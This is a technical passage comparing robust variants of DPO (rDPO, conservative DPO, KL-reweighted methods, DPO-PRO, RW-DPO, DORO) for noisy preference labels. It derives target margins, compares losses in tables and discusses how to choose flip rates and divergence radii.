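Jian and Yang let an adversary flip each recorded label with probability up to ρ, which gives the loss ℓ(m) + ρ · max(m, 0). When ρ = ε, this loss is the same as that of conservative DPO on every pair that the model ranks as labelled, and so are the gradient and the best margin, log((1 − ε)/ε). Conservative DPO, one of the two standard corrections for label noise, is therefore a pessimistic method on those pairs. Like DPO-PRO, it shrinks margins that random flips have already shrunk.

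The two losses differ when the model contradicts the label. The adversary leaves such a label unchanged, but conservative DPO still smooths it, which reduces its pull on the margin by ε. The losses therefore give different margins when one comparison has conflicting labels. If 74% of the labels favour y₁, as in the example above, the margin settles at 0.59 under conservative DPO and 0.37 under the adversary.

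At a flip rate of ε = 0.2, the rDPO loss gives the recorded label a weight of 1.33 and the reversed label a weight of −0.33. Probabilities can't be negative or exceed 1, so these weights lie outside every divergence ball, and neither an adversarial nor an optimistic choice of labels can produce rDPO.

### A loss with no floor

Because of the negative weight, the rDPO loss has no lower bound. As the margin m grows, ℓ(m) approaches zero while −εm/(1 − 2ε) keeps falling. This does no harm in expectation, since flipped labels on the same comparison offset the decrease. But most datasets have only one label per comparison, so there is no opposing label to offset it. A model flexible enough to fit each pair separately can then lower the loss indefinitely by raising every margin, including those of flipped pairs.

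The weight DPO gives a pair's gradient approaches zero as the pair's margin grows, but rDPO's weight never drops below 0.33 when the stated flip rate ε is 0.2, or below 2 when ε is 0.4.

Collecting a few more labels for each comparison may not help. If a share s of the labels favours y₁, the rDPO loss is lowest at

σ(m) = (s − ε)/(1 − 2ε),

which reaches 1 when s = 1 − ε. With ε = 0.2 and five labels, four votes for y₁ are enough to make the best margin unlimited. In the example with p = 0.9, that happens 61% of the time.

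Something other than the loss must therefore stop the margins from growing. Pairs share the model's parameters, so the model may be unable to fit a flipped pair without contradicting similar pairs with correct labels. Short training runs also help. In their film-review experiment, Chowdhury and colleagues trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs on a set of 10,000, or about 1.6 passes. Their theorem avoids the problem by assuming bounded parameters and bounded model outputs. Allowing larger margins loosens the bound through a factor of 1/γ, which is 57 if margins can reach 4 and about 22,000 if they can reach 10.

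The corrected DPO loss has no lower bound because DPO uses the logistic loss. Chowdhury and colleagues note that the same correction works for other losses, such as the squared loss (m − ½)² of IPO, an alternative to DPO. Corrected for flips, that loss becomes m² + ¼ − m/(1 − 2ε), which has a minimum at m = 1/(2(1 − 2ε)). At ε = 0.2, the target margin rises from 0.50 to 0.83 but remains finite.

### Where the rate comes from

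Repeated annotation is one way to estimate ε. If two annotators err independently at rate ε and would otherwise agree, they disagree on a share 2ε(1 − ε) of comparisons, so a disagreement rate of 32% implies ε = 0.2. But annotators also disagree because their preferences differ. On a comparison where preferences split 70–30, two careful annotators disagree 42% of the time, the same as if they shared a preference and erred at a rate of 0.30. With ε set to 0.30, rDPO would treat the whole minority as mistaken and push the margin up without limit. Disagreement between independent annotators therefore gives only an upper limit on ε, and perhaps a loose one.

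Published estimates of annotation noise vary widely. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that found noise levels of 20–40% for both human and language-model annotators, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a range of 5–20% for most real annotation.

Developers can also tune ε like any other setting. Chowdhury and colleagues did not know the noise level in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, so they tried 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and kept 0.1, which gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs. Uniform flips in the held-out labels would not invalidate this comparison, because they move every model's measured accuracy towards 50% without changing the order of the models. But accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, while ε mainly affects its size, so the most accurate value may have little to do with the true flip rate. Each candidate value also requires a training run,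 although the temperature in Wu and colleagues' Dr. DPO may need tuning as well.

The remaining option is to use a default rate. Hugging Face's open-source *DPO Trainer* offers rDPO with any rate from 0 up to, but not including, 0.5. Its documentation gives 0.1 as a typical value, but the default is 0, which gives plain DPO. An older version used the same setting, `label_smoothing`, for both rDPO and conservative DPO, so the same value could push margins up or down depending on which loss the developer had selected.

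### When the stated rate is wrong

Suppose the true flip rate is ε but the developer states e. The expected rDPO loss is then

ℓ(m) + m(ε − e)/(1 − 2e),

so an underestimate leaves part of the shrinkage in place and an overestimate inflates the margins. The denominator makes overestimates worse. Stating 0.1 when the truth is 0.3 leaves an error of +0.25m, while stating 0.3 when the truth is 0.1 leaves −0.50m.

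The table shows the best margins for p = 0.9 and a true flip rate of 0.2, where clean labels would give 2.20.

| Stated rate | rDPO | Conservative DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 0.10 | 1.39 | 0.81 |
| 0.20 (correct) | 2.20 | 0.59 |
| 0.25 | 3.89 | 0.49 |
| 0.30 | unlimited | 0.39 |

A low guess at the flip rate is safer for rDPO. Even the usual 0.1 can be too high. If the labels are clean, that rate produces an unlimited margin whenever at least 90% of annotators prefer one response. In conservative DPO, a high guess only shrinks the margin, though no positive rate brings the margin closer to the true one than plain DPO does. With uniform flips, plentiful data and a flexible model, neither method ranks the two responses wrongly at any stated rate below one half.

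### A rate for each pair

A single ε gives the overall share of wrong labels without identifying them. In the earlier example of careless annotators who favour long summaries, 28% of the labels are flipped, mostly in one direction, and DPO settles at a margin of −0.41 for the better, shorter summary. rDPO with the correct overall rate of 0.28 would move the margin to −0.98, strengthening the false preference. Two recent methods replace the single rate in the exact likelihood loss with a value for each pair. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), from Xu, Ye and colleagues, estimates each pair's flip probability by logistic regression on the responses' lengths, their predictability under the model, and the size of the model's margin. If the estimate exceeds one half, training reverses the label. RW-DPO, from *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026), uses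 no such features. It gives each label a reliability weight, where 1 means trusted, ½ ignored and 0 reversed, and lowers the weight only when the model's preference clearly contradicts the label. Both methods rely on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Luo and colleagues point out that FA-DPO recovers the true preferences only if its model of the flips is correct, and their own guarantee requires an initial DPO fit that already points in the right direction.

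## Which annotation errors each method guards against

KLDPO treats a high loss as a sign that the model has not learned a preference well enough, while Dr. DPO treats it as a sign that the label is probably wrong. Each assumption holds for some datasets. To find out which datasets, one can calculate the margin at which each method would stop training if it had unlimited labels for a single comparison, then compare that margin with the true one.

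### The margin each method aims for

Let p be the share of annotators who truly prefer y₁ to y₂, p̃ the share of recorded labels that favour y₁, and m the margin towards y₁. Suppose the model is flexible enough to set this margin without disturbing any other comparison. DPO then minimizes p̃ℓ(m) + (1 − p̃)ℓ(−m). The slope of that expression is σ(m) − p̃, so DPO stops where σ(m) = p̃, which means

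m = logit(p̃), where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p)).

The workplace-stress example already gave the targets for KL reweighting when seven labels in ten agree. The same calculation works for any p̃, and for a dataset of many comparisons too. At a fixed temperature and on a full batch, both KL objectives have the same minimizers as a plain average over pairs, so each comparison keeps its own minimum. The other methods follow from the losses in the earlier sections. For p̃ above one half, the target margins are:

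- DPO: logit(p̃);
- pessimistic KL: logit(p̃)/(1 + 1/τ);
- optimistic KL: logit(p̃)/(1 − 1/τ) if τ is above 1, otherwise unlimited;
- conservative DPO: logit((1 − ε)p̃ + ε(1 − p̃));
- rDPO: logit((p̃ − ε)/(1 − 2ε)), or unlimited once p̃ reaches 1 − ε;
- DPO-PRO with q = p̃: logit(p̃ − √(ρp̃(1 − p̃))), or zero if that is negative.

Sypherd, Diaz and colleagues (2019) derived the KL rule in another form in *A Tunable Loss Function for Robust Classification*. They study a family of losses indexed by a parameter α, where the best margin for each loss is α × logit(p̃). The family runs from the exponential loss (α = ½) through the logistic loss (α = 1) to the sigmoid loss (α = ∞). Pessimistic KL reweighting is the member with α = τ/(τ + 1), and optimistic KL reweighting with τ above 1 is the member with α = τ/(τ − 1). They also prove that every loss in the family ranks the two responses in the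 same order as the majority of labels.

KL reweighting in either direction therefore changes how confident the model becomes but not which response it prefers. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016) reaches a similar conclusion about pessimistic training in general. With f-divergence balls, such training produces the classifier that was already optimal for the training distribution. The paper calls this surprising because the training was meant to prepare the classifier for a different distribution.

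The formulas also show that, in this idealized setting, these methods can have the same effect as changing β in DPO. The margin is m = βh, where h is the gap between the two log-probability ratios, so KLDPO's target is h = logit(p̃)/(β(1 + 1/τ)). Multiplying β by 1 + 1/τ gives DPO the same target. KLDPO at τ = 1 is equivalent to DPO with β doubled, and Dr. DPO at τ = 2 is equivalent to DPO with β halved. KLDPO's larger runs used β = 0.01 and τ = 0.005, for which the equivalent DPO β is about 2.

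Any further difference between the methods must come from departures from the ideal, which requires a flexible model, many labels per comparison, a fixed temperature, the whole dataset in one batch, and training to convergence. Real runs violate nearly all of these conditions. Most datasets have one label per comparison, so p̃ can only be interpreted as the share of labels among similar comparisons that the model treats alike. DPO-PRO cannot pool labels this way because it needs a probability for each pair. With only one label per pair, it has the same target as DPO.

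### Three pairs

The table applies the formulas to three pairs, with τ = 1 for the pessimistic method, τ = 2 for the optimistic one, ε = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. On the clear pair and the near tie, 20% of the labels flip at random. On the third pair, 30% of annotators prefer the longer response, but 60% of the labels favour it. That would happen if annotators misrecorded three in seven of the preferences for the shorter response and none of those for the longer one.

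| | Clear pair | Near tie | Length-biased pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share p | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Observed share p̃ | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| **True margin** | **2.20** | **0.41** | **−0.85** |
| DPO | 1.05 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Optimistic KL, τ = 2 | 2.09 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| Pessimistic KL, τ = 1 | 0.52 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| rDPO | 2.20 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| DPO-PRO | 0.41 | 0 | 0 |

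Optimistic reweighting and rDPO raise all the margins, while the three cautious methods lower them. Raising them helps on the first two pairs but hurts on the third, where the model already ranks the wrong response higher.

A wrong margin matters more for some pairs than for others. One way to measure this is to take the average pair loss the margin causes on labels that record the true preferences, and subtract the lowest loss any margin could achieve. The next table gives this excess loss, with a fourth column for a clear pair whose labels contain no errors (p = p̃ = 0.9).

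| | Clear pair | Near tie | Length-biased pair | Clear pair, clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.081 | 0.003 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Optimistic KL, τ = 2 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.325 | 0.127 |
| Pessimistic KL, τ = 1 | 0.193 | 0.010 | 0.128 | 0.072 |
| Conservative DPO | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.138 | 0.081 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0 | 0.280 | unlimited |
| DPO-PRO | 0.225 | 0.020 | 0.082 | 0.034 |

No method in the table has low values for every kind of error. If a dataset had equal numbers of length-biased pairs and clear pairs with random flips, plain DPO would have the lowest average of the six methods, at 0.132, followed by rDPO at 0.140. Other settings would change the order, but every method here does better on one kind of error by doing worse on another.

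### Random flips

rDPO is exact here if it is given the right flip rate. Optimistic reweighting comes close without knowing the rate, although its near-perfect margin of 2.09 on the clear pair is partly luck. At a flip rate of 20%, a 60–40 preference needs a temperature of about 2.5 to restore its margin, a 90–10 preference needs 1.9, and a 99–1 preference needs 1.4. For preferences very close to a tie, the right temperature is 1/(2ε). No single temperature is right for all of them, so Dr. DPO at τ = 2 understates the clearest preferences and exaggerates the closest ones.

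If the labels are clean, Dr. DPO doubles the clear pair's margin to 4.39, which raises the expected log loss by 0.127, while rDPO's margin grows without limit.

The cautious methods do harm here. On the clear pair, DPO-PRO recovers less than a fifth of the true margin. If data are plentiful, a developer who only wants the better response to score higher has little reason to switch from plain DPO.

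Birrell and Ebrahimi prove a stronger guarantee for optimistic reweighting. If the radius matches the flip rate, minimizing over both the model and the distribution recovers the true labels exactly, and the solution is unique. The theorem assumes that every example has the same flip rate and a single correct label, and that the model can fit those labels perfectly. The optimal model then predicts them with complete confidence, so a high loss means a wrong label. These assumptions exclude errors that depend on length, as well as honest disagreement, for which complete confidence would be wrong.

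### Close calls and careless slips

Annotators often err most when two responses are nearly equal. These errors matter little, since no method loses more than 0.020 in the near-tie column. Correcting for them across all pairs, however, causes problems. If only the near-ties contain flipped labels, the clear pairs are clean, and the last column of the cost table applies to them. rDPO and optimistic reweighting then inflate margins that were already right, and plain DPO is the best choice in the table.

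A method that judged each label separately might seem able to repair the close calls, but the information for doing so does not exist. Luo and colleagues prove a limit. Suppose one knows the true margin d of a comparison, sees one label, and considers a flip as likely as a faithful label beforehand. A faithful label favours the better response with probability σ(|d|), and a flipped one does so with probability σ(−|d|). The best rule is to declare a flip whenever the label contradicts the true preference, and it errs with probability

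1/(1 + exp|d|).

The error is 40% for the near tie and 10% for the clear pair. It falls to 1% when the true margin reaches 4.6, which means 99 in 100 annotators share the preference. A real method does worse because it has only the model's estimate of d.

Flips are usually less common than faithful labels, which makes an accusation harder to justify. At a flip rate of 10%, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a contradicting label is a flip:

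| True preference | Chance that a contradicting label is a flip |
|---|---|
| 60–40 | 14% |
| 90–10 | 50% |
| 99–1 | 92% |

When annotators are almost evenly split between two responses, a method that discounts labels that contradict the model will discount six sincere minority judgments for every mistake. A high loss is good evidence of an annotation error only when nearly all annotators would agree on which response is better.

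Identifying every flip in a dataset is harder still. Luo and colleagues show that it can succeed if the smallest true margin exceeds log n by a fixed proportion, where n is the number of comparisons. For 60,000 comparisons, log n is 11, so even the most evenly matched pair would need preference odds of more than 60,000 to one. In their equal-odds setting, if a fixed share of comparisons have margins below some bound, the chance of identifying every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows.

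The same limit explains why treating a high loss as a sign of a wrong label works best for careless errors on easy pairs. Luo and colleagues simulated these errors by flipping 5% or 10% of labels, all on comparisons with a true margin of at least 3.5. Their RW-DPO method, which gives each label a reliability weight, flagged 95% of the flips and only 0.8% of the correct labels. PLC-DPO, which sorts pairs into clean, flipped and tied, caught slightly more flips but also flagged 15% of the correct labels.

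They measured accuracy by the angle between the learned preference direction and the true one, in radians:

| Method | Angle error with careless slips |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.078 |
| RW-DPO | 0.092 |
| Exact likelihood with one flip rate | 0.093 |
| Discarding the highest-loss pairs | 0.095 |
| rDPO | 0.147 |
| DPO | 0.150 |

Discarding the highest-loss pairs, a crude form of optimistic reweighting, and using the exact likelihood, which also discounts strongly contradicted labels, both did almost as well as RW-DPO. rDPO barely improved on DPO. The simulation leaves out KLDPO, but KLDPO should do worst on errors of this kind because its weights rise exponentially with the loss.

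RW-DPO flagged a smaller share of accidental flips when they also occurred in closer comparisons. It flagged 98% when flips occurred only at true margins above 4.5, but 70% when they could occur at any true margin above 1.5.

### Errors that follow length or style

On the length-biased pair, every label for the shorter response is correct, because annotators in the example never misrecorded a preference for the longer one. The model has learned to favor length, so these labels have the higher loss. Dr. DPO gives less weight to them and rDPO treats some of them as random flips, so both methods strengthen the false preference for the longer response.

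KLDPO gives the honest labels more weight, so its pessimism helps here for a reason unrelated to distribution shift, but it only halves the false margin. DPO-PRO produces a tie, the least harmful result of the six methods. If each pair had only one label, though, its margin would stay at 0.41, the same as DPO's.

Recovering the true preference takes separate flip rates for the two directions. If ε₀ is the rate at which preferences for the longer response go wrong and ε₁ the rate for the shorter one, then

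p = (p̃ − ε₁)/(1 − ε₀ − ε₁).

With ε₀ = 0 and ε₁ = 3/7, this gives the correct 0.30. The developer can't get these rates from the labels alone and would need a trusted sample or another outside check.

One-sided errors reverse a preference only when they turn a minority of labels into a majority. If all errors favour the longer response, the error rate needed to reverse the preference is 9% when 45% of annotators truly prefer the longer response, 29% when 30% do, and 44% when 10% do. A style bias therefore reverses close preferences most easily, and even a strong bias may leave clear preferences unchanged.

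Below these thresholds, optimistic reweighting can still help. Sypherd and colleagues trained linear classifiers on two overlapping clouds of points and flipped a fifth of the labels in one cloud, so the errors ran in one direction but most of that cloud's labels were still right. With α = 4, which corresponds to optimistic reweighting at τ = 1.33, the dividing line was closer to the ideal than it was with the logistic loss.

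Luo and colleagues also simulated a bias of this sort. Each simulated preference depended on a weighted sum of 10 or 50 features, with 2,000 or 8,000 comparisons and one label for each. Between 10% and 40% of the labels flipped, with flips more likely where a feature unrelated to the true preference was high. They tuned every method on correct labels, an advantage most developers would not have. With skewed features, these were the average errors in direction:

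| Method | All flip rates | 10% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| rDPO | 0.59 | 0.28 | 1.02 |
| Exact likelihood | 0.57 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Discarding the highest-loss pairs | 0.58 | 0.25 | 1.04 |
| PLC-DPO | 0.58 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| RW-DPO | 0.57 | 0.24 | 1.02 |

If the features were spread evenly in all directions, an angle of 0.57 radians would mean ranking 18% of comparisons incorrectly, and 0.15 would mean 5%. When 10% of the labels are wrong, RW-DPO has the smallest error, but it closes less than a third of the gap between DPO and training on correct labels. When 40% are wrong, none of the methods helps.

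Some methods improved the size of the margins. The relative error of the fitted parameters, which reflects both size and direction, fell from 0.67 with DPO to 0.56 with rDPO and 0.53 with RW-DPO. When the features were bell-shaped instead of skewed, the same bias did not change the direction of DPO's parameters, so the damage depends on the mix of responses in the dataset as well as the annotators.

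Luo and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows the reason for the failure most clearly. Suppose the flipped labels are exactly those on which the true preference disagrees with some other rule, such as "prefer the longer response". The recorded labels then follow the other rule wherever preferences are clear. Loss measures disagreement with the pattern in the labels, and these errors are part of that pattern, so DPO learns the rule with low losses and a method that starts from the DPO fit finds nothing to correct.

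### Minority preferences

If instead every label is honest and the dissenters have different preferences, the average loss depends on who uses the model. In the workplace-stress example, where seven in ten annotators prefer sympathy, the margins were 0.85 for DPO, 0.42 for KLDPO and 1.69 for Dr. DPO.

| Share of users who prefer sympathy | DPO | KLDPO, τ = 1 | Dr. DPO, τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
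| 40% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 1.19 |

KLDPO does only slightly worse than DPO if the users resemble the annotators and, as intended, does better once fewer than 65% of users prefer sympathy. When only 40% do, KLDPO still favours the sympathetic response, so its loss is higher than the 0.69 of a model with no preference. Dr. DPO treats the dissenting labels as noise and does worst for these users.

A minority may also ask about different things. If its prompts are rare but its labels agree with one another, the target-margin formulas predict no benefit from any reweighting, because a fully flexible model fits each comparison separately, however rare. Pessimism helps only when the model cannot fit all the groups well at once. For example, Sypherd and colleagues trained linear classifiers on 98 points from one class and 2 from the other. Over 100 runs, the average dividing line at α = 0.65 (pessimistic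 reweighting at τ = 1.9) was closer than the logistic loss's line to the ideal line for balanced classes.

In the two experiments of Sypherd and colleagues, α below 1 works better for rare classes and α above 1 works better for flipped labels. A dataset with both problems therefore has no good setting of α, at least within that family.

### Guarding against both shift and wrong labels

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, showed that pessimism can fail badly when both problems occur together. They trained classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset about whether defendants reoffend. Two pessimistic methods did worse than ordinary training, and their accuracy fluctuated sharply from one pass to the next. Both became stable after the researchers removed the 1,000 records, out of 5,049, that ordinary training fitted worst. When the researchers then flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random,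 ordinary training got only slightly worse, but the pessimistic methods got much worse and became unstable again.

The removal step is weaker evidence than the flipping step, because badly fitted records include correctly labeled hard cases as well as errors. The flipped labels were definitely errors, and the damage they did supports the main objection to KLDPO.

At each step, DORO drops the fraction ε of examples in the batch with the highest losses and finds the worst case among the rest. It therefore treats examples with very high losses as errors and those with moderately high losses as neglected cases. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) adds the same filter to a smoother kind of robust training and describes it as an optimistic layer.

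Zhai and colleagues compared accuracy in the worst-served group on two larger datasets. The task in CelebA is to predict whether a face in a photograph has blond hair, and the task in CivilComments is to predict whether an online comment is toxic. CVaR, one of the pessimistic methods, trains on the fraction of the data that the model fits worst.

| Worst-group accuracy | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|
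| Ordinary training | 53.9% | 64.6% |
| CVaR | 66.4% | 63.9% |
| CVaR with DORO's filter | 72.2% | 68.0% |
| Chi-squared ball | 67.8% | 65.6% |
| Chi-squared ball with DORO's filter | 68.3% | 67.2% |

The filter helped in all four cases, although the gain for the chi-squared ball on CelebA is well within the reported uncertainty. The developer has to supply the filtered share ε, which must be at least the true share of errors, and the size of the smallest group to protect. Zhai and colleagues chose their final models by worst-group accuracy on validation data with known group membership. They found no satisfactory way to choose models without group labels and left the problem open.

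The first requirement is the most awkward for preference data. In a test on CelebA, the best ε was 0.005, but if a tenth of the labels in a preference dataset are wrong, ε has to be at least 0.1. The filter can then discard an entire group if that group supplies less than a tenth of the pairs. It would discard the groups most in need of protection first, because they have the highest losses.

DORO's guarantee is weak at such rates too. It limits the worst group's loss to the larger of two quantities. One is three times the filtered worst-case loss, and the other is

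(3s/α) × √(ε/(1 − ε)),

where α is now the share of the smallest group and s² is an upper limit on the average squared loss for any setting of the model. With α and ε both at 0.1, this comes to 10s. For the pair loss, s is at least 0.69, since a model equal to its reference has that loss on every pair. The guarantee therefore permits a loss of 6.9 in the worst group, ten times that of a model with no preferences.

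Like optimism, the filter also strengthens the majority preference when that preference is wrong. Suppose it removes 20 of every 100 labels on each comparison before KLDPO at τ = 1 reweights the rest. On the clear pair, this leaves 74 labels for the better response and 6 against it, which raises the target margin from KLDPO's 0.52 to 1.26, nearer the true 2.20. On the length-biased pair, it leaves 60 labels for the longer response and 20 against it, which raises the margin from 0.20 to 0.55 in the wrong direction.

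Two later approaches use Wasserstein balls. One, *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO* (Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee, 2023), measures the distance between datasets after ignoring the share ε of the data that would add most to it. It then guards against every distribution within a given radius of the observed data under this distance. The method requires values for ε and the radius. It also requires an assumption that limits how widely the clean data spread, because without one a small share of corrupted points could do unlimited harm.

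Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, object that a single ball combines corruption before training with shift afterwards, which Blanchet and colleagues treat separately. They show that as the radius shrinks to zero, the method of Nietert and colleagues becomes a variant of CVaR, which concentrates on the highest losses. A developer who expected only wrong labels and no shift would therefore end up with a pessimistic method.

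An alternative method handles distribution shift and corruption separately. It accounts for shift by using the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball. For linear models with suitable losses, including the logistic loss of DPO, this equals the average loss plus a penalty on the size of the parameters. To handle corruption, the training algorithm replaces averages with robust estimates, which stay accurate even if an adversary has rewritten a share ε of the examples. The resulting error in the worst-case loss is at most of order √ε. More data does not lower this bound, and halving it requires reducing ε to a quarter of its value.

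The assumptions are strict for language models. The loss must depend on a weighted sum of fixed features, as in a log-linear model, and the clean features must have bounded spread. The ball lets the features change but not the labels, so it covers users who write different prompts but not users who want different answers to the same prompts, which is the case KLDPO is mainly meant to handle.

Developers who know which group each pair came from have a simpler option. *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (2021) combines a negative tilt within each class, which gives less weight to high-loss examples, with a positive tilt across classes, which gives more weight to the class with the highest loss. The test used CIFAR-10 images, with 40% of labels exchanged between similar classes, such as cats and dogs, and only a tenth of the images in those classes kept. The combination beat every other method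 tested except one that trains the model twice.

For comparison pairs, the groups would be populations of annotators. The method would discount an annotator who disagrees with the rest of their population, but still give weight to a population that disagrees with the others. It would need group labels, and most of the preference labels within each population would have to be right.

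## How large the ball should be

A very small ball leaves plain DPO almost unchanged, whether the reweighting is optimistic or pessimistic, and a very large one can result in training on only a handful of pairs. Developers can't choose the radius by minimizing the training loss, because enlarging an optimistic ball can only lower the loss and enlarging a pessimistic one can only raise it. They would always choose the largest optimistic ball, or no pessimistic ball at all. They have to base the choice on outside knowledge, such as the share of wrong labels or the likely mix of future users.

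### From a flip rate to a radius

Suppose a share ε of the labels is wrong, and optimistic reweighting should drop exactly those pairs. They get weight 0 and the others get 1/(1 − ε). Putting these weights into the definition of an f-divergence gives the radius

ε f(0) + (1 − ε) f(1/(1 − ε)),

a formula that Birrell and Ebrahimi use to interpret the size of the ball. It reduces to −log(1 − ε) for KL, ε/(1 − ε) for chi-squared and ε for total variation.

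| Flip rate | KL radius | Chi-squared radius | Total variation radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105 | 0.111 | 0.10 |
| 20% | 0.223 | 0.250 | 0.20 |
| 30% | 0.357 | 0.429 | 0.30 |
| 40% | 0.511 | 0.667 | 0.40 |

Unequal weights on the remaining pairs would only increase the divergence, so reweighting within a KL ball of radius 0.223 can drop at most a fifth of the data.

Theorem 3.1 of Birrell and Ebrahimi, the recovery guarantee from the previous section, uses this radius. It assumes a uniform flip rate and a single correct label that the model can reproduce. It also requires that every wrong label is less likely than the right one, and that the loss is zero only for a correct prediction made with complete confidence. The function f must be strictly convex, which allows KL and chi-squared but rules out total variation.

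The radius has to match the flip rate. If 20% of the labels are flipped, the clean labels lie at a KL divergence of −log 0.8 ≈ 0.223 from the noisy data. A ball of that radius contains them, so a model that fits them has zero loss. A rival model that reverses the true preference on a share s of the comparisons has zero loss only if the reweighting drops every label it contradicts. The labels it agrees with make up 0.8(1 − s) + 0.2s = 0.8 − 0.6s of the data, so dropping the rest takes a radius of −log(0.8 − 0.6s). That exceeds 0.223 for any s above zero, so the rival's loss stays above zero.

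With a radius of 0.357, which assumes a flip rate of 30%, a rival model that reverses up to a sixth of the preferences also reaches zero loss, and the objective no longer distinguishes it from the correct one. As with rDPO, guessing the flip rate too low is safer than guessing it too high, because too small a radius does less damage. At 0.105, which assumes a flip rate of 10%, the wrong labels' share of the weight still falls from 20% to 4%, and the best margin on a unanimous preference is 3.10, compared with 1.39 for plain DPO.

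Comparison pairs seldom have a uniform flip rate or a single correct label. Suppose half the comparisons are easy and have no wrong labels, while the other half are hard and 40% of their labels are wrong. Overall, 20% of the labels are wrong, and a radius of 0.223 is enough to drop them all. But the hard comparisons then make up only 37.5% of the remaining data. Dropping the wrong labels while keeping hard comparisons at half the data takes a radius of 0.255, so a ball sized by the average flip rate gives too much weight to comparisons that are easy to label.

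Honest disagreement is a worse problem. If someone is stressed at work and three in ten annotators sincerely prefer the practical response, a radius of 0.357 is enough to delete all their labels. An error rate of 30% requires the same radius.

A radius chosen this way is a flip rate expressed in other units, so a developer who wanted to set the radius of Dr. DPO's ball in advance would need to estimate that rate. Wu and colleagues designed Dr. DPO partly to avoid this estimate.

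Birrell and Ebrahimi treat the formula as a starting point and search near it by hand. They settled on these KL radii for two sets of small images with randomly corrupted labels:

| Share corrupted | Formula | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 40% | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 80% | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.70 |

All eight are above the formula's value. One reason is that the formula assumes equal weights on the examples that remain, and a ball that also allows unequal weights has to be larger. The exact radius wasn't critical. On CIFAR-10 with 20% corrupted, accuracy was 89.3% at a radius of 0.22 and peaked at 90.3% at 0.27. The worst of the nine radii tested gave 85.1%, compared with 75.5% for ordinary training.

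They also tested a version that chooses the forgotten share r during training. Without a penalty, r would grow towards 1 because forgetting more always lowers the loss, so they added the term C r²/(1 − r). They found C much easier to tune than the radius, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about the same. But they used C = 1 with 20% of labels corrupted and C = 0.05 with 60% or 80%, so the developer needs at least a rough idea of the noise level.

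### From a shift in users to a radius

For pessimistic reweighting, the natural question is how far the mix of users might move. If a group's share of the population rises from a to b and nothing else changes, the KL divergence is

b log(b/a) + (1 − b) log((1 − b)/(1 − a)).

A rise from 10% to 20% requires a radius of 0.044, a rise from 10% to 30% requires 0.154, and a rise from 10% to 50% requires 0.511. A developer could take the expected rise from a market forecast.

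The divergence depends only on the pairs' shares of the weight. A radius of 0.154 lets the adversary triple the weight of any tenth of the data, including a tenth that consists of flipped pairs. If the data contain both flipped pairs and a neglected group, the flipped pairs tend to gain more weight. Suppose 80% of the pairs are ordinary ones with a loss of 0.13, 10% come from a neglected group and have a loss of 1.0, and 10% are flipped and have a loss of 2.13. At a radius of 0.154, the adversary raises the flipped pairs from 10% to 29% of the weight and the group from 10% to only 13%. In this dataset, no KL radius raises the group's share above 14%, because the extra weight goes to the flipped pairs.

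### Why developers fix the temperature instead

Holding the radius constant means solving for a new temperature whenever the losses change. ANTIDOTE does this on every batch with a one-dimensional search. Dr. DPO and KLDPO hold the temperature constant, so the radius changes instead.

For small radii, a pair's weight differs from 1 by about (ℓ − mean)/τ, and the KL divergence is about half the average squared difference. This gives

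η ≈ Var(ℓ)/(2τ²), or equivalently τ ≈ √(Var(ℓ)/(2η)).

If the losses have a standard deviation of 0.5, τ = 1 corresponds to a radius of about 0.125, enough to drop 12% of the pairs. If the standard deviation later doubles to 1, the radius is about 0.5, enough to drop 39%. At the start of training, when the model equals its reference and all losses are the same, the radius is zero.

This relation is only an approximation, although Wu and colleagues state it as an exact lemma. In the earlier example of two pairs with losses of 0.1 and 1.0, the relation gives a radius of 10 at τ = 0.1, but no reweighting of two pairs can have a divergence above 0.69.

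The exact radii show a difference between the two directions that the approximation does not show. Suppose 20% of labels are flipped, τ = 1, and the model's margin towards the true preference is the same on every comparison. A flipped pair's loss then exceeds a correct pair's loss by exactly that margin.

| Margin | Approximate radius | Exact radius, optimistic | Exact radius, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
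| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 1.28 | 0.20 | 1.27 |

As the model grows more confident, the optimistic radius levels off at 0.223, exactly the radius that matches the flip rate. This supports the claim that Dr. DPO can work without an estimate of that rate, at least where wrong labels are the only ones the model contradicts. The pessimistic radius keeps rising towards log 5 = 1.61, where KLDPO would train only on the flipped pairs. Fixing the temperature is therefore safer for Dr. DPO than for KLDPO.

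Early in training, when the losses are almost equal, a method with a fixed radius must use the whole radius on tiny differences between them, so it strongly reweights pairs before the model has learned anything that could justify it. ANTIDOTE can limit this by adding a small constant κ to the temperature, which was 0.05 in most of the CIFAR-10 runs. A fixed temperature avoids the problem because its implied radius starts at zero.

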